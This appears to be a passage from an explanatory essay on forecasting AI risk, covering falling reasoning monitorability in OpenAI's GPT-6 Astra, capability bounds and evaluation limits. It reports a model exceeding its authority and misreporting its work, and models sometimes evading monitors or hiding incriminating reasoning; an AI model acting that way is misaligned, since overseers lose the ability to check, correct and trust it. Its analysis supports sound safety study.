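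Monitoring works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model is doing. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding of a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models to GPT-6 Astra. The model has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from such tests, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning.

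An example with invented numbers shows how less readable reasoning could outweigh better behaviour:

| | Dangerous attempts per million tasks | Share the monitor misses | Undetected attempts per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Newer model | 5 | 20% | 1 |

The newer model misbehaves half as often, but its undetected attempts are twice as common. Its better behaviour might also be harder to verify. If the flags in OpenAI's simulation depended partly on written reasoning, a model that revealed less of its reasoning would receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

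This evidence fits the earlier argument that risk depends on architecture, but it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because GPT-6 Astra is also more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and was trained differently. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work before it writes anything down. The safety experts who objected worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think that the design had made GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

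A cleaner test would apply the comparison suggested earlier to two equally capable models, one that reasons in text and one that reasons mostly inside the network.

### Capability as an upper bound

Defenders of capability forecasts can reply that a system can't cause harm that is beyond its capabilities. Assuming that someone is certain to try gives the worst case, so knowing more about propensity can only lower the estimate. On this view, forecasters should start with capability because it shows which harms people need to worry about at all.

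If the worst case is acceptable, a developer can decide without knowing how likely it is. This would be true if a model could cause at most $5 million of damage even if every copy misbehaved, and its developer could pay for that. If the worst case is $10 billion, the decision depends on how likely it is. With a chance between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, a hundredfold range like the one OpenAI found, the expected damage is between $100,000 and $10 million. A safeguard that would prevent all of it for $50,000 is worth buying anywhere in that range. One that costs $1 million is worth buying only if the chance is above 1 in 10,000, and knowing more about the worst case wouldn't settle whether it is.

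People also act on a worst case when the harm would be severe and they would rather take precautions than wait for a better estimate. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development, and it then tightened security around the model. OpenAI also now monitors the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluation. Neither decision required an estimate of how likely the models were to misbehave.

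All this assumes that the developer knows the worst case, but a model that fails a test may still have the ability. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", but a newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts. On "The Last Ones", performance was still improving when the models reached AISI's limit on how much text they could process. Groups of agents can also do more than any one agent. At Hugging Face, agents shared discoveries and continued each other's work, so a test of a single agent would have underestimated what they could do together.

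*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes conditions under which evaluators could, in principle, establish an upper limit on the dangerous help attackers could get from a model. The evaluators would have to be better at getting that help than any likely attacker, which is more realistic against amateurs than against a state. It would help if evaluators could retrain the model or use a version without safety training and attackers could not, but evaluators would lose most of this advantage if someone stole the model or the developer let anyone download it. A limit is harder to establish for a system that acts on its own, because the system might use abilities that no evaluator has found.

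Even a reliable bound would not have helped OpenAI choose between its two flagship models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable at complex tasks, so its worst case was probably at least as bad. But OpenAI said it shelved that model because it exceeded its authority and misreported its work.
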